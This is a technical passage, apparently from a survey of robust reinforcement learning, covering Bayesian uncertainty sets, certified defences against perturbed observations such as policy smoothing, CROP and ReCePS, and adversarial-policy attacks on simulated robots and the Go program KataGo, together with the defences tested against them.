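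Bayesian sets combine the data with prior knowledge. The designer chooses a prior distribution over the possible kernels, updates it with the observations, and picks a set that contains, say, 95% of the updated probability. Suppose a machine has run for 60 steps without failing. A standard confidence bound puts its failure probability at no more than 0.049. A Bayesian bound is within 0.001 of that if every value was considered equally likely beforehand. If experience with similar machines counts as another 98 steps without a failure, the Bayesian bound falls to 0.019, and the machine's guaranteed value rises from 6.95 to 8.56.

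A 95% confidence procedure produces a set containing the true kernel for at least 95% of possible data sets, whatever that kernel is. A 95% Bayesian set has a 95% chance of containing the kernel given the data and the prior, so its success rate is an average over kernels, weighted by the prior. If this machine's true failure probability is 0.04, it has a 9% chance of surviving 60 steps. If it did, the Bayesian guarantee of 8.56 would be false, because the machine's true value is 7.35, but the confidence-based guarantee of 6.95 would hold.

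### When the set misses the truth but the guarantee holds

Coverage is sufficient but not necessary for the percentile guarantee. If the machine's true failure probability is 0.03 and the set runs from 0.05 to 0.15, the set excludes the true value, but the machine still performs better than guaranteed.

The exact requirement is weaker than coverage. Let $\hat v$ now stand for a policy's robust values in all the states, and suppose for simplicity that the policy picks one action in each state. Write $\hat{\mathcal P}_s$ for the permitted rows for that action. It is enough that, in every state, some permitted row is at least as bad as the true row when $\hat v$ measures the future:

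$$\min_{p\in\hat{\mathcal P}_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r+\gamma\hat v(s')\big]\;\le\;\sum_{s'}P_0(s')\big[r+\gamma\hat v(s')\big].$$

The left-hand side equals $\hat v(s)$, so the step-by-step argument used earlier for a changing kernel also shows that the policy's true value is at least $\hat v$. The true row can lie outside the set, as long as the inequality holds.

Petrik and Russel use this in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, the 2019 paper mentioned in the first section. A confidence region protects against every possible value function, but only the one that the algorithm finally produces matters. They use Bayesian inference to choose the size and position of smaller sets that satisfy this weaker requirement. Because the value function itself depends on the set, one of their methods starts with a few candidate value functions, builds a set that is safe for them and solves the robust problem.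 If the set is not safe for the resulting value function, the method adds that function to the candidates and repeats the process.

Errors in different rows can also cancel out. Suppose the true risk at each of the ten rivers is 0.10, and the designer estimates each risk from 100 trials and adds a margin of 0.059 on either side. Each range contains the true risk about 94% of the time, so all ten do only 52% of the time. But the guarantee for the whole route can be false only if the robot failed at most 40 times in the 1,000 trials, where 100 failures are expected. If the trials are independent, the chance of this is less than one in a billion. If all the trials took place in unusually good weather, the errors would not cancel and this calculation would not apply.

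The opposite can happen when the policy chooses among many actions. Suppose one decision has 20 possible actions, each of which succeeds half the time, and the designer again has 100 trials of each. With separate 95% ranges, an action's lower limit exceeds 0.5 only if the action succeeded at least 60 times, which has a probability of 2.8%. But the robust policy picks the action with the highest lower limit, so its guarantee is false if even one action's lower limit exceeds 0.5, which happens for 44% of data sets. With 99.75% confidence for each action, as the union bound requires, it happens for fewer than 2%.

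## When the agent's observations are altered

A guarantee about the transition kernel does not cover false observations, such as those from the warehouse robot's smudged camera in the first section. The environment transitions from the true state, but the policy chooses an action suited to a different state.

### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* introduced a model for this problem, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of readings that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. For a fixed stationary policy $\pi$, the worst-case values satisfy

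$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Only the policy's action probabilities depend on the false reading $\hat s$. The adversary picks whichever reading does the most harm, so a partially observable MDP, which gives each reading a fixed probability in each state, does not fit this situation.

When the policy is fixed, the adversary can choose what the agent observes in each state separately. The equation therefore has the same product structure as the robust Bellman equation, and value iteration solves it. This means that a worst-case adversary exists and that we can compute it in small problems. In large problems, researchers have to approximate it with trained attackers like those described earlier.

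Finding the best policy is harder. In a robust MDP, a policy can choose its action in each state independently. Here, it must use the same action probabilities in every true state that the adversary can disguise as a given observation. Changing those probabilities can affect all of these states, so improving the policy one state at a time no longer works in general.

### Why memory can help

Suppose a warehouse robot enters aisle A or aisle B with equal probability. It must turn left in A and right in B, and the adversary can make either aisle look like the other. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot turns left when it sees A, and $y$ the probability that it turns left when it sees B. In A, the adversary shows the reading that makes a left turn less likely, and in B the one that makes it more likely. The robot turns the right way with probability

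$$\tfrac12\min(x,y)+\tfrac12\big(1-\max(x,y)\big)\le\tfrac12.$$

Any difference between $x$ and $y$ lowers this number, so the robot does best by ignoring what it sees.

Now suppose the robot passes a red door on the way to A and a blue door on the way to B, and no permitted perturbation can make one door look like the other. A robot that remembers which door it passed always turns the correct way. In experiments, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* found that policies using an LSTM, a type of neural network with memory, can be more robust under attack.

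Memory also gives an attacker more to alter. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained undefended agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. An agent that used the last five observations was much more vulnerable than one that used only the latest. They suggest that the larger input, 20 numbers instead of 4, made the network more complex and easier to attack.

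### The usual limit on perturbations

Most work on observation attacks uses the per-step budget described earlier, $\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon$, which limits the size of the perturbation $\delta_t$. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures size by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an 84 by 84 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a length of 0.84, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a length of 1.

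Many ordinary disturbances are much larger than this. If a cloud dims the whole image by 0.05, the change has a length of 4.2. A white sticker over 10 by 10 black pixels gives a length of 10, and a slight turn of the camera can change most of the pixels at once. These changes would hardly confuse a person, but a guarantee with $\epsilon=2$ covers none of them. It does cover countless patterns of faint noise that no natural event would produce.

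A limit at each step also leaves out attackers who save their effort for the moments that matter. Kumar and colleagues instead limit the total over an episode:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}\le B.$$

Over $H$ steps, perturbations of length $\epsilon$ have a combined Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt H$. With 100 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, this total is 1. An attacker limited only by that total could instead alter a single frame by 1, ten times the per-step limit. In Pong, this might be the frame in which the ball reaches the agent's paddle. A guarantee for a total of $\epsilon\sqrt H$ therefore covers every attack within the per-step limit $\epsilon$, but a guarantee for the per-step limit does not cover every attack within the total. Both guarantees also cover the temporally coupled attacks described earlier, because those attacks satisfy an additional constraint on top of the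 per-step limit.

### Randomised smoothing for one decision

Randomised smoothing computes a certificate, a lower bound that holds for every perturbation within the limit, without analysing the neural network's internals. Jeremy Cohen and coauthors published the standard version for classifiers in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer.

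Suppose the classifier gives a certain answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the input by a length of at most $B$, the share is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, a shift of 0.5 leaves a share of at least 0.91. The answer keeps its majority for every shift up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is 1.16.

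The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. Among classifiers that give the answer on a share $p$ of the copies, the most fragile one gives it everywhere on one side of a plane perpendicular to the shift and never on the other side. The plane lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre of the cloud, and the attack moves the centre towards it by $B$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that no other classifier with the same $p$ loses more of that share.

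### Why the proof fails for a sequence

If the attacker has to fix all its perturbations before an episode starts, one can join the episode's observations into one long input, add noise to every part, and apply the same bound. This doesn't work against an adaptive attacker, because it sees the agent's actions, which depend on the noise, so its later perturbations can depend on the noise too.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode. Suppose the agent's first action reveals whether the first noise value was positive or negative. The attacker then pushes the second observation up if the noise was positive and down if it was negative. Over many episodes, the pairs of noisy observations form two half-clouds displaced in opposite directions. The argument with the plane does not apply because it requires a single Gaussian cloud that moves as a whole.

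### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound still holds. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy uses it. The attacker can base its perturbation on everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise, but must choose it before the current noise is drawn.

The proof replaces a complicated attacker with a simple one, step by step. An attacker that makes random choices can do no more harm than the most harmful of the fixed plans it chooses among, so only fixed plans need to be considered. In the worst case, an attacker also does at least as much harm by using its whole budget as by using part of it.

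Next, consider the last two steps at which the attacker acts. Given everything before them, the worst case again depends on a plane, and the probability of landing on its bad side depends on the length of the remaining perturbation but not its direction. A single perturbation of length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ at the earlier step can therefore replace two perturbations of lengths $a$ and $b$. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first number of the first observation. Such an attack does not respond to anything, so the bound for a single decision applies.

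If the smoothed policy reaches a given return with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under every attack with a total budget of $B$,

$$\Pr[\text{the policy reaches that return}]\ge\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

A policy that wins 95% of its games under noise still wins at least 87% if $B=0.5\sigma$, 74% if $B=\sigma$ and 36% if $B=2\sigma$.

Using the entire perturbation budget on the first observation would probably be a poor attack in Pong. The lemma guarantees that this attack does the most damage only in the worst game with the same $p$. Kumar and colleagues describe such a game, which lasts one step and gives a reward if the first noisy number is below a threshold. This game attains the bound exactly, so improving the bound requires an assumption about the game.

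For returns with more than two possible values, the method applies the bound to each threshold and adds up the results. Suppose a game pays 0, 10 or 20 points, and the policy earns at least 10 with probability 0.99 and 20 with probability 0.90. Its average return is 18.9. With $B=\sigma$, the two probabilities are at least 0.908 and 0.611, so the certified average is 15.2.

These probabilities must be estimated from sampled episodes. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the standard correction for a whole distribution lowers each probability by 0.0136 before the bound is applied, which reduces the certified average to 14.2. The number of episodes also limits how large a perturbation the method can certify. Even if a policy wins all 10,000 games, its true chance of winning could be as low as 0.9997, so the method cannot certify a win probability of one half for perturbations larger than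 $B=3.4\sigma$.

### Results in four games

Kumar and colleagues computed certificates from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. An episode was one round of Pong (about 100 steps), 250 steps of Freeway (a game about crossing a busy road), 200 steps of Cartpole (balancing a pole) or up to 999 steps of Mountain Car (driving a car out of a valley). They made the two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, partly random because in a fully predictable game an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations.

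In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified average reward was higher than the average reward an undefended agent earned under a practical attack. This is strong evidence for smoothing, because it compares a lower bound for the smoothed agent with an upper bound on the undefended agent's worst case. Under an actual attack, the smoothed agents did much better than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose for these games or the attack was weak.

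The method failed for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side scores 21 goals. The certificate has to cover games in which one early perturbation ruins the rest, but the rounds of Pong hardly affect one another. An attacker who wants to do the same damage in 21 separate rounds therefore needs $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6, times the budget for one round. Certifying against that budget would take 4.6 times as much noise, and the agent cannot play with that much noise.

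### Three certificates with a limit at each step

CROP offers three certificates for agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value. All three assume that the observation changes by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, but they guarantee different things.

**CROP-LoAct** certifies single actions. At each step, the policy averages its value estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Rescale these averages to run from 0 to 1, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the highest and second highest. The action cannot change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

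$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big].$$

With $q_1=0.7$ and $q_2=0.6$, this radius is $0.14\sigma$, or $0.10\sigma$ after the correction for sampling error.

In Pong, the radius rises as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and falls sharply once the opponent has missed it. The actions that are easiest to change therefore often matter least to the return. A certificate for the return can allow these actions to change, unlike one that requires every action to stay the same.

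**CROP-GRE** certifies the return of a policy that adds one draw of noise to each observation. Its bound on the average return is, in the words of Wu and colleagues, "too loose to have any practical usage". Its bound on percentiles is better. To bound the median under attack, it takes a lower percentile $p'$ of the returns under noise alone:

$$p'=\Phi\big(-\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma\big).$$

With $H=500$ and $\epsilon=0.1\sigma$, the certified median is the 1.3rd percentile of the returns without an attack. With 10,000 episodes, the method cannot certify any $\epsilon$ above about $0.15\sigma$.

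**CROP-LoRE** searches every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. At each state, it uses the radii to list the actions that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ might produce, and follows each one. It then reports the lowest return it found. The search can take exponential time, and in the experiments it ran for between a few hours and five days. It also requires a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state. Under those conditions, an agent could replay a memorised sequence of actions and be immune to false observations, so the certificate is more useful for comparing policies than for defending one.

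CROP-LoRE's radii hold with 95% confidence at each state, so if the attacker can affect $N$ of the states in the search, the confidence for the whole result is only $0.95^N$, or 60% for 10 states and 8% for 50. Wu and colleagues reply that attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their own model allows a perturbation at every step. The real confidence is probably higher than $0.95^N$, because the inequality used to derive the radii is conservative.

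The union bound from the previous section would fix this with a small loss of precision. With 200 states, each state would need 99.975% confidence, which would widen the margin for sampling error from 1.2% to 2.0% of the range of values.

### Does CROP cover adaptive attackers?

Of CROP's three certificates, only CROP-GRE does not apply to an adaptive attacker. Wu and colleagues explain in CROP's appendix that the proof of CROP-GRE treats the noise for the whole episode as known beforehand, and that CROP-LoAct and CROP-LoRE have no such limitation. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) therefore overstates the limitation when it says that CROP can handle only non-adaptive adversaries.

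The radius in CROP-LoAct covers every perturbation up to a certain length, however the attacker chose it. CROP-LoRE follows every sequence of actions that such perturbations could cause, including those an attacker could cause only by reacting to earlier steps.

The percentile bound of CROP-GRE also holds against adaptive attackers, although its original proof does not show this. CROP-GRE uses the same policy as policy smoothing, and limiting the perturbation at each step to $\epsilon$ limits the total to at most $\epsilon\sqrt H$. Setting $B=\epsilon\sqrt H$ in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula as the CROP-GRE bound.

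| Certificate | Limit on the attacker | Steps in the tests | Confidence | Proof covers adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP-LoAct | Length $\epsilon$ at each step | 500 (Atari) | 95% for each state | Yes |
| CROP-GRE | Length $\epsilon$ at each step | 500 (Atari) | 95% | No, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues does for percentiles |
| CROP-LoRE | Length $\epsilon$ at each step | 200 (Atari) | $0.95^N$ for $N$ attackable states | Yes |
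| Policy smoothing | Total length $B$ | About 100 (Pong), 250 (Freeway), 200 (Cartpole), 999 (Mountain Car) | 95% | Yes |
| ReCePS | Total length, total absolute change, or number of altered actions | As for policy smoothing, without Pong | 99% | Yes |

### A ball around the distribution of episodes

Mu and colleagues certify the average return using a set of distributions, similar to the uncertainty sets of the previous section. Noise makes each episode random, so a smoothed policy has a distribution $p$ over whole episodes. An attack changes $p$ to another distribution $q$. ReCePS replaces the set of distributions an attacker could cause with a ball around $p$ that contains them all, and finds the lowest average return in the ball. The ball may also include distributions that no attack can produce, so the bound is more cautious but still valid.

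If the distance is an $f$-divergence, a family that includes total variation and KL divergence, the problem over all distributions reduces to a search for two numbers:

$$\min_{q:\,D_f(q\|p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_q[J]=\max_{\nu>0,\;\eta}\;\Big\{\eta-\nu\rho-\nu\,\mathbb E_p\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta-J}{\nu}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $J$ is the return of an episode, $\rho$ is the radius of the ball, and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of the function $f$ that defines the distance. The right-hand side averages only over episodes without an attack, so ordinary simulations are enough to estimate it. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose $\nu$ and $\eta$ and another 10,000 to compute the bound. Reusing the first 1,000 could make the bound look better than it is, because the chosen $\nu$ and $\eta$ may suit those episodes by chance.

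The method also covers attackers that change a limited number of the agent's actions. In that case, the smoothing makes the agent choose its worst action with a small probability at each step.

For attacks limited by Euclidean length, Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than policy smoothing at larger budgets, especially in Freeway. If both sets of results are valid, the difference must come from how the two methods allow for sampling error, because a better worst-case analysis could not produce it. One can construct a one-step game whose payoff falls as the first number in the noisy observation rises, and whose returns have the same distribution as in Freeway. An attacker that raises this number by $B$ lowers the average return to exactly the value that policy smoothing certifies when the distribution is known, so no valid method that uses only the returns under noise can certify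 more.

### How large the certified perturbations are

Recent work has raised certified returns mainly by training better policies. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, note that the certified return drops rapidly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows, and that it is far below the same agent's return without noise. They train agents directly for a larger certified radius under a total budget. To keep training stable, each agent's network imitates a second network trained in the usual way. Their agents reach up to twice the certified return of agents trained only with noise. The bound still comes from policy smoothing, so the limit of $3.4\sigma$ for 10,000 episodes applies to these agents too.

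In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extend ReCePS to an objective that penalises variable returns as well as low averages. They find that training with some risk aversion generally raises the certified bound, even when the certificate concerns only the average, and that the benefit is greatest for large perturbation budgets. Too much risk aversion makes the policy overly cautious and lowers the bound.

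In tasks with few inputs, the certified perturbations can be large enough to matter physically. At $\sigma=0.8$, the highest noise level that Kumar and colleagues tried in Cartpole, their 10,000 episodes could certify half of the maximum return up to a total budget of at most 2.5. This is 0.18 per step if the attacker spreads it evenly over 200 steps. If the attacker changed only the reading of the pole's angle, that reading would be wrong by about 10 degrees, and the task ends when the pole leans by 12. The number of episodes sets the limit of 2.5, and the certified budget will be smaller if the agent plays badly under so much noise.

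For images, the perturbations are much smaller. The largest radii for single actions in CROP are for Freeway, at 1.6 for one training method and above 2.0 for two others. A full colour frame has 100,800 brightness values, so a perturbation of length 2.0 changes each by 0.006 if spread evenly, which is less than two of the 255 steps on a normal brightness scale. An attacker could instead use the same length to turn one pixel from black to white, but not two. In a grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels, it could change every pixel by six steps or turn four pixels from black to white. The certified returns are also modest. With $\epsilon=1.2$, CROP-LoRE guarantees the best-performing agent 2 points in 200 steps of Freeway, and with $\epsilon=1.5$ it guarantees 1.

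In Pong, agents tolerate much less noise, and Wu and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03. At $\sigma = 0.03$, the largest $\epsilon$ for which CROP-GRE can certify the median return over 500 steps is about 0.0046. A one-step change to a single brightness value in a frame has a length of 0.0039, but one-step changes to two values have a combined length of 0.0055, which is outside the guarantee.

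## Opponents that search for a policy's weaknesses

The certificates in the previous section assume a limit on how far an attacker can change each observation. In a game, a market or traffic, an opponent can defeat a policy without tampering with any observation, because its ordinary actions in the same environment determine much of what the policy sees. No perturbation limit applies to these actions because the designer never defined one.

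Exploitation also differs from a shift in the environment because an opponent that has studied the finished policy can steer towards the states where the policy plays badly. Weather and wear do not depend on the policy, so they lead to those states only by chance. Suppose a policy plays perfectly except in one kind of position, which arises in one of every 100,000 games against ordinary opponents. A test of 1,000 such games has about a 1% chance of revealing the flaw, but an opponent that can force the position wins every game.

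### Blocking a runner by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such attacks in four contests between simulated robots. These were a penalty shootout, two versions of sumo wrestling, and a game in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. Other researchers had already trained the robots for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which a policy learns by playing against versions of its opponent.

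An adversarial policy learns to beat one particular policy, the victim. In these experiments the attacker could play against the victim as often as it liked, but it could not see the victim's network weights, and the victim did not change. Like the adversary facing a fixed policy in a robust MDP, the attacker therefore has an ordinary MDP to solve, and it can use standard reinforcement learning. If the victim plays action $b$ with probability $\pi_v(b\mid s)$, the transition probabilities are

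$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

where $T$ gives the next state for each pair of actions. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of its victim's training.

The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value.

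| Games won by the blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | At most 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversarial one, so the attack must have worked through what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the attack's success, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. In the penalty shootout, such opponents won up to half of the games, so the evidence that the attack exploited a specific weakness is less clear there.

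The attack did not always succeed. In sumo, where a player that falls over loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attacker did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24, although four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

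Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, by tripping the runner instead of confusing it.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

These contests are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In such a game, some policy has a guarantee against every possible opponent. Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's expected return. Under the usual conditions,

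$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=v^*.$$

Player 1's optimal policy earns at least $v^*$ on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2's optimal policy holds player 1 to at most $v^*$. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Playing against such an opponent is the robust problem from the first section, with the opponent's behaviour as the uncertainty set. In Go, the permitted transitions after each move are the opponent's legal replies and all mixtures of them. The opponent can choose any legal reply in any position after seeing the move, so the set is sa-rectangular. The rules ensure that the set contains everything an opponent can do on the board. The usual doubts about coverage, timing and links between states therefore do not apply. But Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision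 points, so nobody can run value iteration on it, and no existing program is known to play the optimal policy.

Even an exact equilibrium may guarantee little. In a 3-by-3 version of the connection game Dark Hex, the first player can always win, so even an optimal policy cannot guarantee the second player anything better than a loss. With more than two players, the other players may act together against one who follows an equilibrium policy. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exact algorithms for such games do not scale and that the scalable ones lack convergence guarantees. In games that are not zero-sum, an exploitable policy may still be a good one. For example, a car that always brakes to avoid a collision may be driving well, even though an aggressive driver can take advantage of it.

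### Measuring the gap

Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big].$$

A policy's exploitability is the average return of the best possible opponent, or best response, when that opponent plays each side half of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium policy plays each option a third of the time and has an exploitability of 0. A policy that plays rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses ¼ point per game on average to an opponent that always plays paper. A policy that always plays rock has the maximum exploitability of 1, but it still breaks even on average against the equilibrium policy.

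An agent can therefore do well against strong opponents and still have a serious weakness. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a small version of the game used in research. The agent lost 0.72 per game to a policy close to equilibrium, but a best response would have won 2.39 per game against it, slightly more than against an agent that played at random. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, and evaluates its agents against exact best responses instead.

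An exact calculation has to cover the whole game tree. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as possible for small or medium-sized games. Timbers and colleagues call it barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and intractable for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released fast exact calculations for five hidden-information games. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, where a state is everything a player knows at one decision, and a calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

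For larger games, Timbers and colleagues fix the policy and train an attacker against it, as in the robot contests. This gives only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. The bound was close to the exact value in small games, but in a simplified no-limit poker game, the learned attacker won only 1.61 per game from an opponent that always calls, while the best response would have won 2.33.

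Exact exploitability would also be less informative in Go and chess. A program that loses to one brilliant line of play can be as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest asking how much training an attacker needs to beat the program.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were worse than humans at their tasks, so more skilled policies might not have had such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

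The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

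The attacking program loses even to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring-shaped group of stones whose danger KataGo does not detect. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so these players cannot be ranked by strength.

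An optimal policy that played each colour equally often would win at least half of its games against any opponent. The attack therefore shows that KataGo was far from optimal in the worst case, despite its strength in normal play. Self-play may fail to correct such a flaw because both sides share it. A player doesn't learn to defend a ring-shaped group if its opponent doesn't know how to threaten one.

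An earlier, simpler attack tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. The attack won 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues stopped it by adding a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the same attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They found the attack on ring-shaped groups by training a new attacker against the repaired program.

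### Known attackers and new ones

KataGo's developers responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of it. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the earlier result showed robustness only to the original attacker.

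Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in more detail in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developers' continued training on attack positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives attackers' win rates.

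| Defence | Attackers known beforehand | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% for the original attacker | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits for one attacker; 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 for another |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits for the original attacker | 78% at 65,536 visits |

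The defences helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that led the project, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attacker that won 81% against the nine-round version at 512 visits stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days of training, when it still won hardly any games at 4,096 visits. But for each defence, Tseng and colleagues found an attacker that often won against play at or above the level of top humans. Most of these attackers still used ring-shaped groups, in variations that a person would find about equally easy to handle.

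In the nine-round experiment, weak attackers again made a defence look strong. Three of the nine attackers did poorly against the version of KataGo they had trained to beat. The last attacker beat all of the versions, including those three, even when KataGo searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three attackers had got stuck during training, and that the versions they faced were no more robust than the final one.

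Testing a defence therefore requires training new attackers against the defended policy, from more than one starting point. One of the team's attackers started from an early, less specialised version of the original attacker. It found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Reporting the compute used to train the attackers and their results at several levels of search also helps show whether a defence removes a weakness or only increases the compute needed to find it.

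### A few flaws or very many

A commenter on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many errors that a new attacker can always find another. A KataGo developer commenting on *Beyond the Board* favours the second explanation for ring-shaped groups. These groups can combine different sizes, connections between stones and surroundings in an enormous number of ways. They are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over poorly to them. An attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws and has no reason to look for the rest.

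Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so known weaknesses took relatively little computation to repair. The attacker still has the advantage because it trains after the program is fixed and needs only one weakness, while the defender has to remove them all. Tseng and colleagues propose ways to generate attackers with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them.

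Like Wang and colleagues, they also suggest training methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium. One is PSRO, which builds up collections of competing policies much as the GRAD method described earlier does. Another is the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. But Rudolph and colleagues found, over 7,000 training runs in their five games, that PSRO was mostly uncompetitive and that the DeepNash method was usually more exploitable than well-tuned general-purpose policy gradient methods. They tested only the original version of PSRO and trained for only 10 million steps, in games far smaller than Go, so their results do not rule out either method for KataGo.

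### Go, robots and software agents since 2025

KataGo has kept improving, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes its recent move to transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often. But Tseng and colleagues' result for a vision transformer gives little reason to expect a new architecture alone to remove the weakness. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which includes posts from 2025, still describes neural networks for Go as weaker than usual with very large groups and capturing races. No one seems to have published a comparable test of newly trained attackers against the latest networks, so it is unknown how exploitable those networks are.

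A match in July 2026 shows the difference between exploiting a program and outplaying it. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin simplified the position early in that game and protected his lead. By contrast, one of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert but not a professional of Shin's standing, used the ring-shaped attack to beat a KataGo bot that had received nine extra stones.

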